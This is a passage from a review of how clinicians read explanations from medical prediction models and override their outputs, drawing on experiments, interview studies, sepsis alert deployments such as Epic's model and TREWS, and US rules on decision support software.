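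Having clinicians judge a case before seeing the model's output did not measurably reduce accuracy in the dermatology study, and it at least ensures that they consider the case independently. It is therefore a reasonable default for reading scans or photographs, although the evidence that it prevents errors is weak. It is rarely possible with ward alerts, because doctors often go to the patient in response to the alert.

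### Comparing the experiments

| | Kayser and colleagues | Xu and colleagues (physicians) | Spitzer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 85 students and doctors, no specialist radiologists | 153 primary care physicians | 101 radiologists |
| Task | Accept or reject one finding | Name a skin condition from a photograph | Name a diagnosis from a scan and short history |
| Accuracy of the model | 70% | About 79% | 65% to 80%, depending on format |
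| Same predictions in every format | Yes | Yes | No |
| Written reasons compared with the prediction or ordinary answer | No overall difference, more agreement | 8.1 points less gain, not significant | 7.2 points more accurate |

The third experiment was the only one that found a clear overall benefit from longer written reasons, and the only one in which the format also changed the diagnoses. The other two kept the diagnoses the same and found no significant overall difference between text and a prediction alone for people with medical training. All three results are therefore consistent with the idea that written reasons mostly make people more willing to agree with the prediction.

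Expertise probably helps, but these experiments do not show by how much. Radiologists working in their own field rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses when they read the ordinary answer, which fits the idea that specialists judge advice against what they already know. But the same kind of specialist accepted most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of a ranked list. The physicians in the dermatology study were not dermatologists and had only a photograph, without the history or examination they would normally rely on, so their results are weak evidence of how doctors judge advice in a familiar specialty with their usual information.

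Overriding a wrong prediction also required more in some tasks than in others. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, anyone who rejected a wrong finding had given the right answer, whereas the radiologists and primary care physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis still had to find the right one. Step-by-step reasoning supports a single conclusion, and although a ranked list offers alternatives, the radiologists mostly failed to use them.

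Studies of specialists who see text and marked image regions together are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), dermatologists who were given both had more trust and confidence than with ordinary AI support, though that need not mean they made better decisions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) measured the performance of 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, a significant difference. But 20 did worse with explanations, while 34 did better and 22 did not change.

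*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the layout of the reasons matters. It showed 22 general practitioners explanations from a conversational AI as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. The doctors studied each lung case for up to 90 seconds before seeing the AI's advice, then chose one of three diagnoses. Layout had no significant effect on accuracy, but this is weak evidence that layout is unimportant, because average accuracy was already 97.5% with a more reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, which left little room for any layout to help. The doctors trusted highlighted text most and liked it best, but it did not make them more accurate. As in Kayser and colleagues' study, clinicians' preferences did not show which explanations helped them most.

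The language models in the three main experiments are well behind current ones. Xu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4V from early 2024. Spitzer and colleagues tested their radiologists in November and December 2025 with advice from a GPT-4 version that was almost two years old. Kayser and colleagues trained their own, much smaller model. Newer models are more accurate, so a format that encourages agreement should help more on average. But they also write better, and may produce a plausible clinical argument for a wrong diagnosis more often than the older models did. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, wrong suggestions with well-rated text misled readers most.

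## What clinicians say they need from an explanation

Developers often ask clinicians what they want from an explanation before choosing what to display, although in the experiments, the explanations clinicians preferred were not reliably the ones that helped them. Researchers collect the answers through interviews, questionnaires and think-aloud sessions, in which clinicians talk through a decision as they make it. Unlike an accuracy score, these methods can show why a clinician dismissed an explanation.

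### Conflicting explanations of one alert

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Eleven had used decision support before, but none of it involved AI. In online sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers showed the participants two patients flagged by a model that predicts when a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning score, up to eight hours ahead. Each alert came with two lists of the three main factors, each from a different explanation method. For one patient, the first list put the vital sign that set off the warning at the top, while the second left it out. For the other patient, both lists included the sign but ranked it differently.

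The conflict did not trouble most clinicians, because they planned to settle it by assessing the patient. Twelve of the 14 described an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, which they would weigh with everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same decision. If one list gives breathing as the reason and the other gives blood pressure, a nurse will go to the bedside either way. Some also favoured whichever list was closer to their own view. A senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". Three clinicians, however, worried that an ambiguous factor could cause confusion.

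Rahman and colleagues conclude that such discrepancies are not a major concern as long as the alerts are accurate. But a doctor who gets an alert doesn't know whether it is accurate, and the explanation was supposed to help them judge that. Both alerts in the study were correct, so it cannot show how clinicians would handle conflicting explanations of a false one. The researchers also treated a list as more correct if it named the vital sign that set off the warning, which does not test faithfulness. A model that predicts eight hours ahead may have relied on another sign that changed earlier, so the list that seemed wrong could have been the faithful one.

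The clinicians valued explanations that were clear, plausible and actionable. Ten wanted data such as trends in vital signs. They had less use for facts like length of stay, since everyone on the unit already knows that long stays bring complications. Seven wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional.

Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but the participants had never used this kind of AI tool at work, so the conclusion is a forecast. If it is right, clinicians will have stopped reading the explanations by the time a usually reliable model makes a rare mistake.

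### Negotiating with treatment advice

Unlike an alert, a treatment recommendation proposes what the clinician should do. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 24 intensive care clinicians from one US hospital system thought aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients taken from real records. The recommendations came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known research model that sorts patients into 750 groups and estimates which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor dose gives each group the best chance of survival. Nobody knows whether its advice is right for a particular patient. The researchers chose moments when its advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

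Participants saw the first patient without AI, the second with a recommendation in words, the third with a SHAP chart of five features as well, and the fourth with a chart comparing five possible treatments. The researchers identified four patterns of behaviour from the participants' comments.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision as if it were not there |
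| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected, adjusted or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed it fully or decided alone |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

Negotiation is hard to classify when counting overrides. One clinician decided to follow advice to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. Another agreed with a vasopressor but would have tried fluids first and waited a couple of hours. A study that requires an exact match would count both decisions as overrides, while one that accepts a match on either treatment might count both as adherence. Negotiation may also produce a treatment that the model did not recommend and the clinician would not have chosen alone, with unknown effects on the patient.

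Clinicians often had good reasons to reject advice. Eleven mentioned bedside checks that the model could not use, such as raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. Clinicians also objected to doses that made no practical sense. The model's third-highest fluid level was only 75 ml over four hours, which one doctor compared to "sprinkling water on her".

Other rejections were less well founded. One clinician could not see why a low level of blood urea nitrogen would favour fluids over vasopressors, and went against the advice. But the chart came from a second set of models, trained to predict which of the 750 groups a patient belonged to, and it showed which features put the patient in that group. Even if the chart was faithful to the grouping, it did not explain how the group led to the choice of treatment, which was what the clinician wanted to know.

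### A tool with a blind spot

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, used an online questionnaire to study CORONET, a tool that recommends whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. The 23 participants, who included consultants, junior doctors, nurses and a pharmacist, made decisions about ten invented patients. They saw a recommendation and a severity score from 0 to 3 for every patient. For the last five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot showing the patient among those used to train the model, who were coloured by outcome.

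One recommendation in each set was deliberately wrong. Each would have sent home a patient who needed admission because of recent chemotherapy, a risk that CORONET does not account for. Eight of the 23 participants overrode the error shown without an explanation, and 12 overrode the one shown with it. The difference is only four people, and the two errors involved different patients, whom everyone saw in the same order, so the explanation may not have caused it. The SHAP chart was unlikely to expose the error directly, because it divides the score among the tool's inputs and has no bar for a risk the tool leaves out. In the questionnaire, 57% of participants reported that explanations had not changed their understanding of when and why the tool went wrong, and another 17% reported understanding this less well.

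Explanations did not reassure participants overall. When the tool agreed with their own decision, 22% felt more reassured with an explanation than without one, but 35% felt less reassured. Explanations seemed more useful to people who were unsure what to do. In such cases, 52% found the tool more helpful and 22% found it less helpful.

Wysocki and colleagues also suspect that explanations contributed to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. Participants who followed the recommendation took a median of 38 seconds with an explanation and 48 without. Those who went against it took 84 seconds with an explanation and 61 without, although this second difference was not statistically significant. The researchers infer that people accepted explanations quickly when they agreed with the tool and thought harder when they did not. They may be right,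 but the cases with explanations came last, when participants had more practice and may have been hurrying. Nine finished a questionnaire designed to take 30 minutes in less than 15. Confirmation bias is a reasonable guess, but the times can't establish it because they don't show what anyone believed before seeing the recommendation.

### Requests that recur

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians a high-risk score for a patient who looked well. The clinicians wanted to know which features drove the prediction, what information it lacked, how certain it was and how the patient's condition had changed. They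 wanted this information to help them decide what to do. They could accept a model that was sometimes inaccurate if the reasons for its errors were clear.

Clinicians in other settings made similar requests in later studies. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, held half-hour interviews with 11 Dutch clinicians from fields including general practice, surgery and oncology. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried a model on synthetic patient records. The model uses questionnaire answers to predict which of four conditions a patient needs treatment for: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

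Six requests recur across these studies, some about how the model reached its output and others about how far to rely on it.

| Request | Reasoning or reliability? | Would an answer help detect a wrong output? |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts about the patient it used | Reasoning | Yes, if a fact is wrong or irrelevant and the list is faithful |
| What it did not see | Both | Yes, when the clinician knows the missing fact |
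| How it performs on patients like this one | Reliability | It identifies risky groups, not single errors |
| How certain it is | Reliability | Sometimes, but not when the model is confidently wrong |
| What changed since the last score | Reasoning | Yes, especially a single faulty reading |
| What to do next | Neither | Only if the next step is a check |

Feature attribution is meant to meet clinicians' request for the facts behind a prediction. Four of the ten Toronto clinicians asked for the variables that had driven the model's decision, and 20 of the 23 participants in the CORONET study wanted to know the contributing features. Even a roughly faithful list of features can expose a mistyped value, but clinicians need a more faithful list to spot when the model has relied on a bad cue.

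The most direct help with CORONET's two errors would have been to tell clinicians what information the model did not use. A line stating that the tool does not account for complications of chemotherapy needs no attribution method, and its developers could check that it was true. A similar statement would also have helped a doctor in Sivaraman and colleagues' study who assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart), did not find it on the five-feature chart, and had to guess where the recommendation came from. A fixed statement covers only what the tool always leaves out, so the screen would also need to list values missing for the current patient.

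About half of the Dutch clinicians brought up the model's training data or validation without being asked. An Australian doctor would trust a system sooner if it had outperformed clinicians in a similar hospital with similar records. Clinicians can use a model's results for similar patients to judge when to be wary, though those results cannot show that the current output is wrong. Deciding which patients count as similar is difficult, and Tonekaboni and colleagues found that clinicians recognized this too, since two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways.

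In the CORONET study, the most common request was for a measure of the model's uncertainty, which 22 of the 23 participants wanted. A violin plot helped the Danish psychologists trust their model. The plot is narrow when the estimated probability is fairly certain and wide when it is not. A wide plot is a good reason to look again, but a narrow one can be falsely reassuring, because a model usually calculates its certainty from the same data as its prediction. A certainty score for CORONET could have been high for both of the patients it wrongly recommended discharging.

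Requests to see what has changed come mainly from intensive care, where a score may update every few minutes. Suppose a ward score jumps from 45 to 67 and a single new breathing rate accounts for 18 of the 22 points. A nurse who saw this would know to count the patient's breaths again, but a list of factors behind the total of 67 might bury that reading among older problems. To be faithful, the display has to explain the difference between the two scores. A graph of the patient's vital signs shows only how the patient has changed, and the model may have responded to something else.

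Advice on what to do next can make a model's errors easier or harder to detect. If an explanation suggests repeating a blood test, the result may show that the alert was false. If it suggests starting antibiotics, a clinician who follows it acts on the model's conclusion before checking it. Several of the Australian clinicians wanted the display to name a likely cause, such as sepsis, and not just report a raised temperature. That would save time when the model is right, but a model trained only to predict deterioration does not diagnose the cause.

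### Stated preferences and measured decisions

A serious weakness of these studies is that clinicians can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful to the model. Twelve of the 14 Australian clinicians linked trust to agreement with their own thinking. The Danish psychologists liked seeing features for and against a prediction, which resembled their own reasoning. Developers who follow such preferences will tend to choose explanations that sound like a good clinician, whether or not they reflect what the model is doing.

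Developers can introduce the same bias before any clinician is involved. Sivaraman and colleagues tried several explanation techniques and report that the one they used gave shorter and more "clinically sensible" results than the others. Choosing a technique this way is understandable when designing an interface, and they are open about it, but it favors plausible explanations.

Clinicians may also want explanations to help them persuade other people, which an unfaithful explanation can do as easily as a faithful one. The Toronto clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. A junior doctor in Australia expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust data on a screen more than someone's intuition.

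What clinicians say about an explanation can also differ from what they do with it. In the sepsis study, adding the feature chart raised the advice's rated usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43). Clinicians also reported that the advice did more for their confidence when it included the chart. Yet they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with every version of the advice, compared with 33% when they could not see it. Each figure is based on only 24 decisions, so the study could have missed a modest effect on agreement. More agreement would not necessarily have been better, since nobody knew which treatments were right. In the CORONET study, more people overrode the error that came with an explanation, but average ratings of trust and satisfaction did not change significantly. Neither study supports using ratings as a substitute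 for measuring decisions.

The samples are also small and probably unrepresentative. The Toronto clinicians already knew about machine learning in medicine, and Röber and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to agree to an interview. Twelve mentions among 14 people show that a concern exists, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is among intensive care staff.

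The best argument for this research is that an explanation nobody reads cannot help anyone, however faithful it is. One of the Australian doctors said that clinicians use the tools that take the least effort. In the sepsis study, clinicians who ignored the advice sometimes did not mention it while thinking aloud, although it was clearly marked on the screen. Developers need to know about such reactions before they spend months making an explanation more accurate.

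Interviews can also show which purposes a format suits. Röber and colleagues showed their participants a simple example explained with feature scores, rules and counterfactuals. Most preferred feature scores because they could read them at a glance, but one found them "not believable" for a complex decision. Rules seemed closer to how doctors think and gave a firmer basis for a decision, though two clinicians thought a long set would be too complicated to use on the spot. Counterfactuals took longer to understand, and one clinician objected that they shift attention from the current patient to an imaginary one. The clinicians in Toronto found similar past cases somewhat useful for diagnosis, but not in an emergency.

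Clinicians' answers are good evidence about which questions an explanation should address and whether busy staff could read it. They are also good evidence about practical faults, such as a fluid dose that no doctor would order.

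## Overrides in hospitals that use prediction models

In a hospital, unlike in a vignette, clinicians receive alerts while caring for other patients, and overriding an alert can have consequences for the clinician as well as the patient. The most complete records of what happens come from alerts for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals accept many false alerts to get earlier warnings.

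### What the clinician sees and can do

Epic Systems, the maker of the deterioration index, also sells one of the most widely used sepsis models. The model scores every emergency and hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert. The alert often appears as a pop-up in the patient's record, and the clinician can act on it or close it.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins, replaced a pop-up at one 285-bed hospital that appeared whenever a patient met two criteria for inflammation and one for organ damage, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. A clinician who gets a TREWS alert can open a page that shows the software's analysis and record whether the patient has sepsis. This creates a record when the clinician disagrees with the alert, which closing a pop-up may not do.

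Duke University has used Sepsis Watch, a sepsis prediction model, since 2018. Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team watch its dashboard of emergency patients and phone the treating doctor about those at high risk, and the doctor decides whether to treat. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, reports that the model performed well when researchers tested it across several health systems. That result supports the model's accuracy but does not show how often doctors disagreed with the nurses or who was right.

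The main evaluations of these systems show how many alerts clinicians have to judge and, for TREWS, how clinicians judged them. They tested the model's accuracy or the alert as a whole, so they cannot show whether an explanation changed anyone's decision.

### Alert volumes with the Epic model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, did poorly in most independent tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. Alerts appeared in 4.9% of visits, but only 7.6% of the alerts were correct within a six-hour window. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the warnings gave no advance notice of sepsis.

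One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. A faithful feature list could have exposed this by showing doctors their own prescription among the reasons for the alert.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems after they switched. The new version did better than the old one at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. For comparison, the researchers set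 each site's threshold at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | High scores per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The last column looks much worse than the one before it because it counts every high score separately. A patient who stays above the threshold for two hours produces eight high scores. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for a patient, for example for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Even if each patient is counted only once, staff would have to assess four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

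At these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. A doctor who moved between the two would have to relearn what the number means, and a list of contributing factors would not help with that.

The new model's correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or cultures. They could therefore give clinicians new information, unlike many alerts from the old version. But in the first hour after arrival, the model's scores are unreliable without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that hour, and Wong and colleagues excluded them from the accuracy figures. They did not measure whether the alerts changed treatment or saved lives.

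### How clinicians responded to TREWS

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS flagged 31,591 patient visits at five hospitals, and clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Early warnings, few false alerts* contrasts that rate with about 10% for older tools. It also notes that Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded the company that sells TREWS.

Clinicians can respond to most alerts and still override most of them. Here they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they judged, an override rate of 62%. Most of these overrides were right. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients whom researchers later classed as having sepsis, and the published counts imply that they confirmed about a quarter of the rest. In the earlier arithmetic of overriding, this means they corrected about 75% of wrong outputs and spoiled 29% of right ones.

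That comes to about 15,400 correct overrides and 2,200 harmful ones, or seven to one. Overriding was better than treating every alert as sepsis unless one missed case does as much harm as seven needless treatments, and many doctors would say it does at least that much. However, some of the harmful overrides were probably not mistakes when the clinicians made them. In TREWS, clinicians enter whether the patient has sepsis now, and a patient flagged early may not have developed it yet. A clinician who enters "no" may also return an hour later and start treatment.

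Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients in the evening and at night, and when the patient lacked typical symptoms. Emergency staff and people who had recently used the system dismissed fewer of them. When a patient lacks typical symptoms, an explanation might help by showing what else raised the score. It is less likely to help a clinician who dismisses an alert at night because they have too many other patients to see.

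### Whether prompt confirmation saved lives

In the best-known result for TREWS, which covers 6,877 patients with sepsis, patients were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for other differences between the groups, their mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

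All of these patients had the alert, and the comparison is between clinicians' responses, which nobody assigned at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of a small or overwhelmed team, which might be slow to answer the alert and slow at everything else. Its patients would do worse even if the alert had no effect.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that 600 patients fall ill on well-staffed shifts, where 12% die and clinicians promptly confirm 80% of alerts. Another 400 fall ill on overstretched shifts, where 20% die and clinicians promptly confirm 40%. Suppose also that confirming an alert does not affect survival.

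| | Well-staffed shifts | Overstretched shifts | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 480 patients, 12% died | 160 patients, 20% died | 640 patients, 14.0% died |
| Not confirmed promptly | 120 patients, 12% died | 240 patients, 20% died | 360 patients, 17.3% died |

In this example, staffing alone produces the same 3.3-point gap. That requires a strong factor that the researchers failed to adjust for, and they adjusted for as many as they could, so part of the measured benefit may well be real. But the clinicians' judgement also complicates the comparison, because they were more likely to dismiss alerts for septic patients with unusual symptoms or other severe illnesses, and these patients may have been harder to save regardless of care. The comparison could also understate the benefit if clinicians responded fastest to patients who were obviously dying.

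A trial that randomly assigns the alert avoids this problem. Only three of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) measured patient outcomes or treatment, and one of those was a randomised trial from Thailand. With the machine learning alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is firmer evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster antibiotics alone do not show that clinicians dismissed the right alerts.

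### What an override rate can show

An override rate is easy to calculate, but hospitals may misread a high one as a sign that staff distrust the model. In the table, staff on each invented ward receive 100 alerts and dismiss 80.

| Ward | Correct alerts | False alerts dismissed | Correct alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff judge well | 20 | 78 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Staff dismiss at random | 20 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
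| Model is poor | 5 | 79 of 95 | 1 of 5 |

The second ward is an extreme case of alert fatigue, in which people who have seen too many false alerts stop considering them individually. Retraining its staff or reducing the number of alerts could save patients. On the first ward, trying to lower the override rate would mostly lead to unnecessary treatment. On the third, the model needs to be replaced. Because all three wards have the same 80% override rate, a hospital can use that rate only as a reason to look at individual cases.

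Alert fatigue is a common complaint. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) found that many trainee doctors considered existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. An opinion article, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026), reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. The figure is second-hand, and it does not show why staff left the rest unacknowledged or how often they went to the bedside without acknowledging the alert.

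Even a hospital that reviews its cases can miss harmful overrides. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition that counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If a doctor wrongly dismisses an alert and the patient never receives antibiotics, the records will show no sepsis and the override will look correct. An alert can also persuade a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, which makes the false alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts could have inflated the model's measured accuracy in this way, though sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

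Some published override rates do not measure clinicians' decisions. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025), a language model, Qwen 2.5, diagnosed heart disease from 6,689 old hospital records, and a formula decided which diagnoses to "override". The override rate fell from 73.9% to 49.3% and then 14.9% as the model's explanations became more transparent. No clinicians saw the explanations, so the drop does not show that more transparent explanations lead clinicians to override less often.

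The model rated its own confidence and transparency. A formula combined its confidence, the similarity between its diagnosis and the one in the record, and the length of its answer. Each level of transparency had its own weights and pass mark. In the table, a hypothetical diagnosis scores 0.75 for confidence, 0.3 for similarity and 1 for length, and only the transparency label varies.

| Transparency label | Combined score | Pass mark | Result |
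|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.665 | 0.55 | Accepted |
| Moderate | 0.640 | 0.65 | Overridden |
| Low | 0.550 | 0.70 | Overridden |

Whether a diagnosis passes depends partly on the model's self-rated transparency, so the rule itself creates part of the downward trend. Confidence accounts for much of the rest. The definition of the most transparent group also required high confidence, and about two thirds of the group fell in the top confidence band. Among diagnoses with a stated confidence of 80% to 89%, the override rates were much closer together, at 55.4%, 49.9% and 42.3%.

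The counts also contain an error. The first rate is reported as 73.9%, but the text gives it as 99 of 157 cases, which is 63.1%. A table in the paper gives 116 of 157, which is 73.9%, so the percentage is probably right and the 99 a mistake. Yu and colleagues plan to compare their formula with real doctors' decisions, but so far the study shows only how a filter they designed behaves. The formula also could not be used on a new patient, because it needs the correct diagnosis as an input.

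### Following an alert believed to be wrong

*The Wall Street Journal* described the opposite problem in 2023. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. Beebe had cared for cancer patients for 15 years and was sure the alert was wrong. The patient had leukaemia, which can raise the white blood cell count much as an infection does, and the alert did not account for this. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and Beebe said she would face discipline if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, which carried a small risk of infection, and the alert was false.

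Beebe had one of the best reasons to override an alert: she knew a fact about the patient that the software had missed. An explanation listing the white cell count might have helped her convince a doctor, but she did not need it to form her own view. In the hospital's defence, leukaemia also makes serious infections more likely, and a missed case of sepsis is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. A rule that makes nurses test every flagged patient could save lives overall. But under that rule nurses no longer act as a check on the model, and a hospital should not count them as one. Its records would also show their compliance as agreement with the alert. Some proposed laws would protect clinicians who override a model in cases like this.

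Nurses describe similar constraints in newer accounts. In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a November report from the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) follow a fictional nurse called Susan through a shift assembled from real nurses' experiences. Susan had asked for the night off but is working because all week she could not find anyone able to override the scheduling software. While she is with one patient, a remote "virtual nurse" interrupts to send her to another who is at risk of falling. Wells and Park also report that employers often expect nurses to work with untested tools without saying who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

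AI Now openly criticizes the AI industry and argues in its report that the technology shifts power away from nurses. The report's composite character can show what kinds of problem occur but not how often, and the example concerns a work schedule rather than a clinical prediction. The missing override is still relevant because an employer could just as easily leave an override out of a clinical tool.

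Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, is more hopeful about sepsis models. Goettl told Hagland (2026), in the interview *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, about a heart rate that climbs from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. A simple alarm reacts only to the last reading, while a model could detect the trend. But Goettl shares the concern that developers build tools without nurses and add to nurses' work, and wants a working triage nurse involved whenever a hospital redesigns triage.

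Seniority and unclear roles can also discourage people from using a model's output at all. In *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)*, Thai and Lum (2026) interviewed 27 nurses and other clinicians at Singapore General Hospital. Since 2023 the hospital has used a model that predicts death within 30 days of surgery and long stays in intensive care. Staff thought the model could help with ambiguous cases but did not know what to do with a high score. Because of professional hierarchy and vague roles, nobody felt responsible for the model, and using it became a formality. In such a hospital, a low override rate might only mean that no decision depended on the prediction.

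### Radiologists who questioned the result

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) watched radiologists work with AI in three departments of a large American hospital. The tools helped them look for breast cancer and lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. In all three departments, the results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain.

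Of the three departments, only the one that read lung scans regularly took the software's results into account in its final decisions. Its radiologists had developed ways to examine a result by relating it to their own knowledge. Radiologists in the other two departments had no such practice and generally kept to their own judgement.

The radiologists who did not interrogate the results would have a high override rate, but they rejected right and wrong results alike, so they were not detecting errors. They did in practice what the intensive care clinicians who ignored sepsis advice did in Sivaraman and colleagues' think-aloud study. The lung radiologists engaged with the results by doing extra work of their own, without an explanation from the software. The fieldwork does not show whether that work made their diagnoses more accurate, and a department with a longer queue of scans might not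 have time for it.

### Time, authority and feedback

Hospitals have to give clinicians time to check alerts. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) warns that having a human in the loop is not enough if clinicians cannot detect errors, lack time to question the outputs, or receive too many of them. At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were less likely to respond promptly after a day with many alerts. If checking an alert properly takes five minutes, a ward that receives 24 in a shift needs two hours of staff time. If the hospital does not allow for that time, clinicians will dismiss or accept alerts quickly, whatever explanation is displayed.

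Clinicians also need the authority to disagree with a prediction and a way to record their disagreement. An override button is useful only if the person who knows the relevant fact is allowed to press it, and Beebe could not do so alone. If the form offers only "agree" and "dismiss", a doctor who intends to reassess the patient in an hour has to misreport that decision. A list of reasons can help, but busy clinicians may pick whichever one closes the window fastest, so hospitals should not assume that the recorded reason is the real one.

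A recorded override can correct one decision, but somebody has to read the record, look for similar cases and change the model or the protocol to prevent similar errors. If Beebe had been able to enter "leukaemia" as her reason, ten similar entries might have led the hospital to adjust its alerts for the whole oncology ward.

It is unclear how many hospitals have a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee AI software after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use, none of which reported one. The article does not identify the review, and its headline overstates the finding. Researchers may not have mentioned mechanisms that existed, and 12 studies cover a small share of the hospitals using such software.

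Published guidance has a similar gap. Evans (2026) examined 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating data-driven decision support. Most recommended involving clinicians at some stage, but none suggested this for monitoring a product once it was on the market. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians largely relied on their institutions to make sure the software was trustworthy, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with its errors.

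## Legal requirements on explanations and overrides

Lawmakers have begun to regulate what developers and hospitals must tell clinicians about a prediction model, and whether clinicians may disagree with it. The main US and European texts call for information that a clinician can review, interpret or request, but none sets a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

### Which decision support US law exempts

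The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring device.
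2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

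The FDA interprets these criteria in guidance it issued on 29 January 2026, which replaced a version from 6 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes the later version. The guidance is not binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to regulate.

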